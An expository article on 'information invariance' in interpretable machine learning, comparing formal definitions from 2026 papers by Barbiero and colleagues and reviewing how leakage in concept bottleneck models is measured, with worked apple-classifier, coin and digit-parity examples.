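# Information invariance: checking that an interpretable model ignores what it should not depend on

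## Interpretable representations and the information they should leave out

Information invariance is a requirement for machine-learning models that people want to understand. A model meets it if its output depends only on the information its users intend it to use. Pietro Barbiero and colleagues named the requirement in 2026, as part of an effort to make interpretability (roughly, how well a person can follow and predict what a model does) something an engineer can test.

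*The Standard Interpretable Model* by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) uses as its running example a classifier that outputs whether an image shows an apple. Suppose its users intend it to recognize apples only by their small size and round shape. Then the output should be the same whether an apple is on a kitchen table or on grass. Rotating the image should not change the output either, because rotation doesn't affect the apple's size or roundness. If moving the apple from table to grass changes the output from "yes" to "no", the output depends on something other than size and shape, and a user who reasons from those two properties will mispredict it without any warning.

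A neural network first turns its input into internal numbers, called the input's representation, and then computes its output from them. A representation may contain three numbers or several thousand, and often nobody can say what any single number stands for. A concept is a property that a person can name and judge, such as "round", and that a model may use as an intermediate variable. A concept score is the number that the model assigns to an input for one concept. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga's teaching slides, *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give the example of a model that scores one image 0.9 for "stripes" and another 0.1. Scores like these are soft because they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a hard score is either 0 or 1.

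Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2020. It first predicts concept scores and then computes its output from those scores alone. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga describe it as an encoder that maps the input to the scores and a predictor, usually a simple weighted sum, that maps the scores to the output. In the apple example, the predictor could add the scores for "small" and "round" and output "apple" whenever the total exceeds 1.5. An image with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 totals 1.7 and is classified as an apple, while a melon with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 totals 1.0 and is not.

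This predictor never receives the background, but the encoder does. If the score for "round" drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when the apple lies on grass, the total drops to 1.4 and the answer flips, although the apple is just as round. A bottleneck therefore moves the problem from the output to the scores, and soft scores can carry information beyond their concepts, which researchers call leakage. A second difficulty is that a tennis ball is also small and round. CBMs are built on the assumption that the concepts alone suffice to predict the target perfectly, and Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga note that accuracy falls significantly when the list of concepts is incomplete.

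### Information in bits

"Information" here has the exact meaning that Claude Shannon gave it in his theory of communication. The starting point is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. If a variable A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

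Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Let A be a fair coin flip. If B is a faithful report of the flip, nothing remains uncertain and I(A;B) is 1 bit. If B is the flip of some other coin, B does not help at all and I(A;B) is 0. Now let B be the report of a friend who misreads the coin one time in ten. After hearing the report one is still in the position of someone facing a 90% coin, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report was worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

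The same arithmetic explains why an apple classifier might come to depend on grass. Suppose that half of the training photographs show apples, and that the background matches the label 90% of the time, with apples mostly on grass and other things mostly indoors. The background then carries 0.53 of the label's 1 bit of information, so training rewards a network for using the grass. Suppose also that two concepts, size and shape, together determine the label in these photographs. The background then adds no information once both concepts are known, and a model could ignore it without losing accuracy. But a model could also still use the background, because it carries information about the label even though that information is redundant.

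When the concepts do not determine the label, leaving out everything else can remove information that would help predict it. Concept scores are computed from the input, and no computation can add information about the target that the input did not contain. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that if the representation contains information about the target that the concepts miss, a model that their requirement restricts to the concepts has strictly less information about the target than an unrestricted one. The apple classifier would be in that position if the photographs included tennis balls.

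### Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

The idea of keeping relevant information and dropping the rest goes back to the 1920s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. For example, ten flips of a coin with unknown bias can produce 1,024 different sequences. The number of heads takes only eleven values, but it is a sufficient statistic for the bias. If seven flips came up heads, there are 120 possible orders, all equally likely whatever the bias is, so the order adds no information about the bias. For a fair coin, the full sequence has an entropy of 10 bits and the number of heads about 2.7, so the summary discards over 7 bits without losing any information about the bias.

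Exact sufficiency is rare in messy data, where one usually has to trade size against usefulness. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek gave that trade a formula in 1999 with the information bottleneck. Given an input X and a target Y, the task is to find a code T that makes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

as small as possible. The first term is what the code retains about the input, the second is what it retains about the target, and the number β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Two fair coins are enough to see it work. Let X be both flips and let Y be the first one. A code that records both flips retains 2 bits about the input and 1 about the target, for a total of 2 − β. A code that records only the first flip gets 1 − β, and an empty code gets 0. Whenever β is above 1, the best choice is to record the first flip and drop the second. The second coin plays the part of the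 background.

Neither idea requires the summary to be understandable to people. A network could compress its images perfectly into three numbers such as −2.2, 1.3 and 0.1 (an example from the literature discussed below) without showing its users why it answered "apple". The line of work that led to information invariance also requires the information that remains after compression to take the form of concepts that a person shares with the model.

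### Why nobody can check a model input by input

Most earlier definitions of interpretability were informal. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) suggested that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently, and Murphy (2023) wrote that a universal mathematical definition does not exist and never will. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) cite both and object that such statements do not translate into principles for building a model, a practical problem that led them to compression.

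Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) turned the 2016 intuition into a procedure. Their proposal, which first appeared in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* in February 2025, calls a system interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. They illustrate this with Donald Duck, who has lost the manual to his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. At position 1, the display reads 3 and he is freezing. He turns the wheel to 6, and after a while the display reads 1 and he is sweating. He concludes that turning the wheel up makes the room hotter and the display number lower, so he tries position 4 and expects to be comfortable. The display changes to 2, and he is comfortable, as he predicted.

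Donald can now reach the same conclusion in two ways. He can follow the machine from wheel to display and then translate the display reading into "comfortable", or he can first translate the wheel position into "medium heat" and reason from there in his own terms. Barbiero and colleagues call the agreement between these two routes inference equivariance, and it is their formal criterion for interpretability. Whether the criterion is met depends on the user and the setting. Donald may understand positions 3 to 6 but not know what happens at 8.

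A person could check a thermostat with eight positions by trying them all, but this becomes impractical with a hundred knobs. A complete check of a system with n yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2ⁿ entries, one for each possible state. Checking only a sample of states does not help much, because agreement on the sample does not guarantee agreement on the rest, and the inputs on which a user most needs a correct forecast may well be ones nobody has seen.

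Barbiero and colleagues state that for images of 10×10 binary pixels, the table would already need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga repeat the comparison in their slides. It is wrong, because a hundred binary pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms is around 10⁸⁰. The comparison would hold from 17×17 pixels upward, which includes the 64×64 images elsewhere in the same slides. The error does not affect the argument. Exhaustive checking is still infeasible, even for a picture much too small to show an apple, because 2¹⁰⁰ images would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

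*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (August 2025) replaces the exponential table over the raw input with a smaller one. The paper assumes a set of variables C, far fewer than the pixels, that preserves almost all the information about the output, so that I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X). It also requires that, once C is known, no pixel adds information about the output. The user can then ignore the pixels and study how the output depends on C. For an apple classifier with hard scores for "small" and "round", the table has four rows. Each row covers every image with those two scores, whatever the background, so one check applies to a practically unlimited number of photographs. Barbiero and colleagues prove that such compression, together with a sound translation between the model's terms and the user's, is both necessary and sufficient for a check that takes fewer steps than the exponential table.

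That saving depends on the output ignoring everything else. If grass can still change the answer, the row for "small and round" has no single correct entry, and a user who relies on the four-row table will make confident mistakes. The main reason for wanting information invariance is that it justifies this shortcut. The test also has to examine the model because, as the grass example showed, the concepts may contain everything relevant in the data while the model still uses something else.

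The shortcut reduces the number of variables, but the table still grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Ten binary concepts give 1,024 rows, and twenty give more than a million. Barbiero and colleagues cite the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven variables at a time, give or take two. So a computer may be able to verify a compressed model that is still too complex for a person to understand. The table also covers only the step from concepts to output, so four correct rows don't show whether the model scores "round" the way its user would.

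What a model should ignore also depends on which concepts it uses. One example in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* turns the background of an image blue, and the concept scores should change because the background's colour is one of the concepts. The same edit should change nothing for a classifier that uses only "small" and "round". The set of concepts therefore has to be fixed before anyone can tell whether a model satisfies information invariance.

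### The four symmetries

In January 2026 the authors restated these ideas in terms of symmetries, in a paper later accepted at a workshop on compositional learning at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. For example, flipping the sign of a number is a symmetry of the absolute value, since |−3| = |3|. For a model f, a representation z and a transformation g, the condition is f(g.z) = f(z), which means that transforming the representation doesn't change the output. The advantage of this formulation is that one can test it by applying the transformation and checking whether the output changes.

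*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* puts forward four of them, and presents it as a hypothesis that four suffice to define interpretable models. Information invariance is one. The other three are:

- Inference equivariance, carried over from the 2025 papers, requires that the model's reasoning and the user's reasoning lead to the same result from the same input.
- Concept-closure invariance requires that a translation between the model's concepts and the user's preserve which objects fall under each concept, so that "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".
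- Structural invariance requires that the model combine its concepts in a form that the user can reason with, such as a weighted sum for someone who is at home with weighted sums.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which followed in June 2026 and has since been revised, regroups the material into three symmetries. These concern what the concepts mean, how the output depends on them, and how a model may combine them. Inference equivariance no longer has a separate entry. The requirement that outputs not depend on anything outside the shared concepts is now the second symmetry. Its mathematical form has changed from a condition on what a representation retains about the output, in the January version, to a condition on which changes leave the output unchanged.

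## Stating the requirement: two formal versions

Checking that an apple classifier ignores the grass requires a formula, and the work of 2026 contains two: the sufficiency condition, from January, and output invariance, from June. A model can meet the first and break the second, so a claim that a model "satisfies information invariance" is hard to interpret unless the speaker says which version they mean.

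### The sufficiency condition

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* treats a model as a rule that gives, for every input x, a probability p(y|x) for each output y. The model meets the sufficiency condition if one can replace this rule with two steps that have the same overall result. The first step turns the input X into a representation Z, and the second computes the output Y from Z alone:

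p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z) p(z|x),

where the sum runs over all values z that the representation can take. Z must also have far less entropy than the input, H(Z) ≪ H(X), since otherwise one could satisfy the formula by copying the whole input into Z.

Because the second step uses nothing but Z, it follows that

I(Y;X|Z) = 0.

The left side is a conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X still provides about Y once Z is known. It equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), the uncertainty about the output Y given Z minus the uncertainty given both X and Z.

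Take an input of three independent fair coin flips, X = (X1, X2, X3), each recorded as 0 or 1. The model's output is Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if the first two flips differ and 0 if they match. The input has 3 bits of entropy. The output is 1 half of the time, so H(Y) = 1, and the input determines it completely, so I(Y;X) = 1. Now let Z = X1 XOR X2. Someone who knows Z has no uncertainty left about Y, with or without X, so I(Y;X|Z) = 0 − 0 = 0. Z keeps the whole 1 bit that the input carries about the output while cutting the entropy from 3 bits to 1, and a full table of the model shrinks from eight rows to two. Other choices of Z do worse:

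| Z | Entropy of Z | Rows in the table | Bits kept about Y | Bits lost about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 and X3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 XOR X2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, no single flip provides information about whether the first two differ, so someone who measured the three inputs one at a time would get 0 bits for each and might discard them all. The August 2025 wording allows the same mistake. Barbiero and colleagues require I(Y;Xj|C) = 0 separately for each input variable Xj outside the set C. If C contains only the third flip, it passes, because given X3 neither of the other flips alone adds information about Y, even though together they determine it. A companion requirement, I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X), excludes this C, but someone who checked an image pixel by pixel and skipped that requirement would accept a set like this one.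 The January condition avoids the problem by putting the whole input into one term.

The condition doesn't require Z to determine the output, because the model's own randomness doesn't violate it. If the model gave the correct XOR 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, X and Z would carry the same 0.53 bits about Y, and I(Y;X|Z) would still be 0.

The definition gives no threshold for ≪, so it's unclear how small Z has to be, or whether 1 bit is "far below" 3. The August 2025 theorem about checking in fewer steps requires only that concepts be fewer than input variables. Ninety-nine binary concepts for a hundred binary pixels would meet that condition, but they would only halve the table, from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 2⁹⁹.

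Entropy can also be a poor guide to the length of the table. The January paper infers from H(Z) ≪ H(X) that the table for Z is exponentially smaller, which is right when all values are equally likely. But suppose one value of Z occurs 99% of the time and 1,024 rare values share the remaining 1% equally. The entropy of Z is then about 0.18 bits. If the input is Z plus one fair coin flip that the model ignores, its entropy is 1.18 bits. Dropping the flip removes 85% of the entropy but only half of the rows, from 2,050 to 1,025. Compression is meant to leave fewer cases to check, so a checker should count the cases as well as the bits.

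### Why the first version lets the grass through

The January paper introduces Y as the task's labels but also uses it for the model's predictions, and the two differ whenever the model makes a mistake. If Y is the true label, the condition describes the data, and it can hold even if the model classifies by grass alone.

If Y is the model's own output, the condition constrains the model only weakly. Suppose a classifier answers "apple" if and only if the object is small, round and lying on grass. Let Z record these three facts. Z has at most 3 bits, compared with many thousands of pixels, and once Z is known, the pixels add no information about the answer. The classifier therefore meets the sufficiency condition exactly, even though Z includes information about the background.

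For any model without randomness, Z can be the output itself. A yes-or-no classifier then has a Z of at most 1 bit, I(Y;X|Z) is 0, and the table has two useless rows that only map each answer to itself, such as "apple" to "apple". The short table in the coin example was of this kind, because X1 XOR X2 was the output. The condition alone therefore excludes hardly any image classifier. This makes it less surprising that the January paper counts both sparse decision trees and deep neural networks among the models that can satisfy information invariance by design. Its own reasons are that sparse trees select a few features, and that networks exploit the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that realistic inputs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

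The January framework has a further step that can detect the dependence on grass. After compressing X into Z, it factors the model again through concepts C, so that Z adds no information about the output once C is known. Let "small", "round" and "on grass" be independent and each true half of the time, and let C contain only the first two. For three of the four combinations of size and shape, the answer is "no" whatever the background. For small, round objects, a quarter of the total, the answer depends on the grass, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. I(Y;Z|C) is therefore 0.25 bits instead of 0, and the classifier fails. But this step belongs to the separate symmetry about concepts and their translation, so a checker who applied only the sufficiency condition would have approved the classifier.

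### Output invariance

*The Standard Interpretable Model* puts the concepts into the requirement itself. Let c(z) be the list of concept scores for a representation z, with one score for each concept in the vocabulary that the model shares with its user. A change g is concept-preserving if c(g.z) = c(z). Output invariance then requires

f(g.z) = f(z) for every concept-preserving change g.

The letter Z means different things in the two papers. In the January paper, it is the small summary at the end of the compression. In the June paper, z is whatever the model f receives, and Barbiero and colleagues give embeddings (the internal numbers of a network), pixels and tokens as examples. Anyone running the check therefore has to specify the stage at which they make the changes. If f starts from an internal representation, a test of f does not cover the earlier layers that computed this representation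 from pixels, and the background may already have altered it there.

In the three-coin example, whether a model passes depends on the vocabulary. If the concepts are X1 and X2, the only concept-preserving change is to flip X3. This doesn't change X1 XOR X2, so the XOR model passes. A model that outputs X1 XOR X3 fails because its output changes. If the only concept is "the first two flips differ", flipping both X1 and X2 also preserves the concept. The XOR model still passes, but a model that outputs X1, which passed under the first vocabulary, now fails.

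A coarser vocabulary makes the test stricter, because more changes must not affect the output. If the vocabulary includes every pixel, there are no changes left to test and every model passes. The classifier that answers "apple" only for small, round things on grass fails when the vocabulary contains only "small" and "round". It passes if somebody adds "on grass", which is reasonable as long as the users know they have agreed to let the model depend on the grass.

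Barbiero and colleagues also distinguish compliance near a single point from compliance everywhere. Near a point, the requirement covers small changes to one z, and they measure violations with a subspace score computed at one point at a time. A local result for one photograph does not cover a large change, such as replacing a kitchen table with a lawn.

### How the two versions are related

If output invariance holds for all inputs, then any two inputs with the same concept scores get the same output. The model is therefore a function φ of the scores alone, f(z) = φ(c(z)). If the model has no randomness, then I(Y;X|C) = 0, where Y is the model's output and C the scores. This is the equation in the sufficiency condition, with the shared concepts in place of Z. Unlike the sufficiency condition, output invariance does not let the checker choose Z, and it does not require Z to be small.

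The converse does not hold, even when C replaces Z. Mutual information is an average over the inputs that occur, while output invariance covers every change in the stated range. Suppose that the third flip always equals X1 XOR X2 in the data, like a background that always matches the label. A model that outputs X3 then gives the same answers as the XOR model, and the concept X1 XOR X2 leaves 0 bits of its output unexplained. Flipping X3 alone changes the output without changing the concept, but the resulting input has probability 0 in the data and so contributes nothing to the average. If the match held only 90% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.47 bits and reveal the problem.

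In *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Probabilistic Symmetries*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2026) separately studied the link between compression and invariance by generalizing the information bottleneck. Their method compresses a system while preserving its divergence, a measure of how far it is from a chosen family of probability models. With suitable families, they characterize several symmetries exactly, including invariance of the output's probabilities given the input. Their exact result applies to discrete variables with full support, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above 0. The example with the third flip lacks full support, and there a calculation in bits can miss a dependence that changing the input would expose.

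### Whose concepts stay unchanged

The formula c(g.z) = c(z) does not specify who or what assigns the scores. In the earlier example, the bottleneck's score for "round" dropped when the apple lay on grass, which lowered the total from 1.7 to 1.4, below the threshold of 1.5.

If we judge concepts by the model's own scores, moving the apple changed a concept, so output invariance does not apply and the model passes. Any model that computes its output from the scores alone passes this version by construction, however badly its encoder behaves. A person would judge the apple to be as small and as round as before, so under that reading the move preserved both concepts. The model then fails, because its answer changed from "yes" to "no".

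The two versions can also disagree in the other direction. If somebody squashes the apple and the model's scores don't change, the change is concept-preserving according to those scores, so the output must stay the same, and it does. According to a person, the shape has changed, so the requirement doesn't apply. The model's shape score is wrong, but the model passes both versions because the error is in what that score measures.

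Barbiero and colleagues define a separate symmetry for meaning, which requires the model's scores to rank objects in the same order as the person's. Under the June definition the two orders must be identical, so objects that tie for the person also tie for the model, and the two readings of "unchanged" coincide. However, the constraint the paper derives to measure compliance covers only pairs that the person ranks differently. An apple on a table and the same apple on grass tie for roundness, so the calculation excludes them.

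This matters most for concepts a user judges with a plain yes or no. The June text required the model to reproduce such concepts exactly. A later version requires only that everything with the property score higher than everything without it. Suppose round objects score 0.8 on tables and 0.5 on grass, and everything else scores below 0.4. All the ranked pairs are then in the right order, so the check on meaning passes, as does output invariance by the model's own scores. But the apple still changes from "yes" at 1.7 to "no" at 1.4 when someone puts it on grass.

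To find this fault, a checker has to ask people which changes left the concepts unchanged, which is slow and expensive. The model's scores can be computed easily for millions of inputs, but passing a check based on them supports only the narrower claim that the input affects the output only through the scores.

### Methods that the authors rule out

Changing the formula changes which models pass. A sparse decision tree satisfied the January condition because it sorts inputs by only a few yes-or-no questions. A comparison table in *The Standard Interpretable Model* describes a tree as a model whose concepts are its inputs, c(z) = z, which would mean that its output depends only on concepts. Barbiero and colleagues object that raw inputs are rarely concepts that a person shares. A tree that tests whether a particular pixel is darker than a set value fails output invariance, even if it has only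 three questions, because it depends on something outside the vocabulary of "small" and "round". A tree that uses a patient's age and blood pressure can pass. The January paper raised the same objection to trees that work on pixels, but treated it as part of its symmetry for concepts.

Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, is more contentious. LIME makes many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs, while SHAP averages what each feature contributes in combination with different subsets of the others. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* argues that both fail information invariance because they operate in the original input space and do not guarantee a smaller Z that captures what matters for the output, so checking the model stays intractable. The June paper objects instead that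 the methods treat input features as if they were shared concepts and place no limit on how features may combine. Many different combinations can produce almost the same predictions, which makes it hard to tell which one the model uses.

A defender of LIME could answer, among other things, that LIME isn't a classifier. Whether a small sufficient Z exists depends on the network, and running LIME on the network doesn't change that. According to the January paper, a deep network can satisfy information invariance, and it would still do so if someone explained its outputs with LIME. The objection does establish that an attribution cannot prove compliance.

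The defender can also point out that Barbiero and colleagues cite local stand-in models of the LIME type as an example of steering a model through its concepts near a single point. Local checking is also sometimes tractable. A photograph divided into ten patches has 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible patches, and a computer can try them all. The result holds only for that photograph, and hiding a patch is different from changing an object's size or shape. But if the model's answer changes when the patch with the grass is hidden, that is good evidence of a violation. And where the input features are already concepts, as in a table of patient records, the objection about meaning no longer applies, as the June paper acknowledges.

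So the reasons given justify not using attributions to certify a model, but not leaving them out of a check entirely.

The dispute over mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks, is mostly about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it is trained to reconstruct the original closely. In January, the authors excluded sparse autoencoders because their features may combine into outputs in arbitrary ways, which breaks structural invariance. In June, they added that reconstruction enforces output invariance only indirectly.

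That addition is correct, as a small example shows. Suppose a representation is (10, −10, 0.5) and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the third number. An autoencoder that drops this number loses about 0.1% of the representation's squared length but all of the information that determines the answer.

A defender could feed the reconstruction to the network in place of the original. The output would then depend on the dictionary's features by construction, though the network might lose accuracy. If the reconstruction were perfect, output invariance would hold trivially, because any change to the representation would change at least one feature. Even then, nothing ensures that the features match concepts people share. Barbiero and colleagues note that a new version of the model may have different features, which someone must then match to human concepts again.

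### Whether one definition can serve everyone

If no universal definition is possible, as Murphy holds, then trying to settle disputes like these by formula is pointless. The January paper fairly presents the case for this view, which is that researchers have listed many desirable properties, such as modularity, simplicity and stability, without agreeing on principles, and that what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. The paper replies that the lack of formal grounding caused much of this disorder, and that a universal definition can still take the user into account. According to the paper, three of its four symmetries do.

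Information invariance is the exception. Its January formula contains an input, an output and a summary, but no user, which is also why it could not rule out the classifier that relied on grass. The June version includes the user by tying the requirement to shared concepts. In that version, Barbiero and colleagues also present the whole theory as a template. They write that different premises about the user give a different theory, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry.

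This answers Murphy only in part. Two checkers can agree on every symbol in f(g.z) = f(z), let different people judge what is round, and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The formula provides no way to choose between the judges. The requirement has a universal form, but its verdicts depend on what one enters into it, which is closer to Murphy's position than the heading "rebuttal" suggests.

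A related objection is that four symmetries may not be enough, since words like "simple" still lack an agreed formal meaning. The authors reply that others can extend the framework, and in June they listed as an open question whether their symmetries are exhaustive.

### What a checker has to write down first

Before applying either formula, a checker has to fix the following, here with the apple classifier as the example:

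- The vocabulary. It might consist of "small" and "round" only. Whether these concepts are enough to recognize apples is a separate question.
- Whose judgement counts. This could be the model's own scores or the verdict of named people. If it is people, the checker also has to say whether they give grades or a plain yes or no, and what happens when they disagree.
- The range of inputs and changes. One choice would be photographs of single objects, on tables or on grass, at any angle, with all changes made to the pixels and none to the internal representation. In August 2025, Barbiero and colleagues described interpretability as a spectrum, on which a model that a user can predict for only some inputs is partially interpretable. Stating the range makes clear which inputs a claim covers.
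- The tolerance. Taken literally, f(g.z) = f(z) fails if the total moves from 1.70 to 1.69.

The tolerance needs care because a small change in a score can change the answer the user sees. If the checker allows the total to move by 0.05, an object can go from 1.52 to 1.48 and lose the label "apple" without breaking the rule. Setting one limit for the score and another for how often the answer may change is safer. Charvin and colleagues relax exact symmetries in a more principled way. They define "soft symmetries", which hold approximately, and tie the degree of approximation to how strongly one compresses the system. In simple synthetic experiments, stronger compression revealed additional symmetries that held less and less exactly.

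A limit in bits has its own weakness because it averages over all inputs. Even a limit as small as 0.01 bits would admit a model that follows the concepts perfectly in 99% of photographs but answers based on the background alone in the remaining 1%, with "apple" and "not apple" equally common there.

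## Measuring what concept scores carry beyond their concepts

A concept bottleneck model always passes output invariance when judged by its own scores, so any fault must lie in the scores. A set of images with known labels and concepts is enough to check the scores for leakage, the information they can carry beyond their concepts, without asking people about every altered photograph.

Leakage is possible because a soft score can take more values than are needed to encode its concept. Suppose a model gives round red objects 0.9 for "round" and round green objects 0.8, while red objects of other shapes get 0.2 and green ones 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model's concept accuracy is 100%, but the four values also reveal the colour. If half of the objects are round, half are red and the two properties are independent, the hard concept has 1 bit of entropy and the soft score has 2, because it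 also encodes colour. A predictor that receives only this score can separate red apples from green ones, and a user who reads 0.9 as "almost certainly round" and 0.8 as "probably round" won't notice that the score carries colour.

### Leakage about the task and leakage between concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. A score can tell more about the label than the true concept does, or more about another concept than the true concept does. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a paper that argues for keeping some leakage, writes the two conditions as

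I(Ĉi;Y) > I(Ci;Y) for leakage about the task, and

I(Ĉi;Cj) > I(Ci;Cj) for leakage between concepts.

Here Ci is the true value of concept i, Ĉi is the model's score for it, Cj is another concept and Y is the label. Concepts are often related to the label and to each other, so the true concepts serve as a baseline, and leakage is only the information a score carries beyond what the true concept carries. For example, if most small objects in the data are round, even a perfect score for "small" carries some information about roundness.

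Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the first kind. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model can learn to store signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information about spread, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

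The two kinds have different consequences for information invariance. If the score for "small" is a little higher for round objects, the output can still depend on size and shape alone, so output invariance holds even when people are the judges. However, the score no longer measures only size. If the score for "small" is higher on grass, information from outside the vocabulary can reach the output, and the model may break the requirement.

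### The digit-parity test

To judge whether concept scores carry too much information, we need a task where we can calculate the best accuracy possible from the concepts alone. A common choice is to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using a model with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". If all ten digits are equally frequent, hard (yes-or-no) values of these concepts determine the answer for the 20% of images that show a 4 or a 5. Of the other eight digits, four are even and four are odd, so a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy with hard concepts is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

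The same calculation works in bits. Parity has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.8 bits remain on average once the concepts are known, so the concepts provide 0.2 bits of information about parity. Any accuracy above 60% or information above 0.2 bits is leakage.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran this test with the digits 3 and 4, which limits accuracy from the concepts alone to 60%. Their model reached 59.6% with hard concepts and 64.2% with soft scores.

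The surplus is larger in an extreme version that Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues had tried a year earlier in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and the best possible accuracy was 50%. They first trained the encoder on the concepts alone, then froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from its scores. That network reached 69% accuracy, which implies that the scores carried at least 0.11 bits about parity. The encoder had never received parity labels, whereas earlier work had attributed leakage to joint training, in which the encoder also learns from the task labels.

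A soft score for "is a 4" can carry information about other digits because it depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between 4s and everything else, and different digits lie at different distances. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

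They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each was a random plane that divided the space of images in two, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. The task was again parity, for images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% | 3.40 |
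| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% | 6.26 |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% | 9.39 |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% | 14.12 |

A similar network that received all the pixels reached 99%. The leakage is in the last column, and it grows with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also take the rise in the hard column as evidence that hard concepts encode more than intended. But the hard column contains only facts about where an image lies, and a hundred such facts do describe the image, even if no person would find them meaningful.

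### What makes scores leak

Parisini and colleagues measured how several design choices affect leakage. The first is λ, the weight on concept error in joint training, which minimizes λ × (concept error) + (task error). A small λ lets the encoder adjust the scores to reduce task error. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero. When λ exceeded about 10, either task performance dropped or leakage increased again.

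Models that used unbounded concept scores (logits) leaked more at their best setting than models whose scores stayed between 0 and 1.

When the list of concepts is incomplete, the encoder can improve predictions by passing on the missing information. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%, and leakage increased in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the predictor was too simple for the task. For example, a weighted sum cannot compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true" from two hard scores, but it can succeed if the encoder shifts the scores to compensate.

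A small experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows the effect of a missing concept. Three independent yes-or-no concepts determine the label, which is "yes" if at least two of them are true. The model had only two of the three. Its best possible accuracy from those two is 75%, because they agree half of the time, which settles the label, and otherwise the model has to guess. The paper mistakenly gives about 83%. A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly 75%. The bottleneck with soft scores exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1, so its surplus was at least 15 points, about twice what the paper's figure implies.

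### Comparing accuracies

The simplest measure turns this comparison into a formula. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy,

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0),

where ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. The checker trains a predictor on the true concepts, measures its accuracy on test images and subtracts the result from the model's accuracy. The method needs true concepts and labels but no access to the scores. It applies only to models without a residual, since a residual may legitimately bring in other information.

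One of their datasets contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes" that cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover. The true concepts allowed an accuracy of 60%. A standard CBM reached 91.19%, 31 points higher and close to the 92.68% of an unrestricted network. Its concept accuracy was 96.74%, so checking that figure alone would not have raised concern.

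A surplus of 0 is much weaker evidence of no leakage than a positive surplus is of leakage. On a dataset of bird photographs with 112 concepts, the true concepts predicted the species perfectly, so no model could have had a surplus, however much its scores leaked. Mistakes can also offset leakage. One of the models that Kalampalikis and colleagues built to avoid leakage reached 57.1% on the clothing task, 2.9 points below the ceiling. Its Λ is 0, but some leakage could have raised its result without pushing it past the ceiling.

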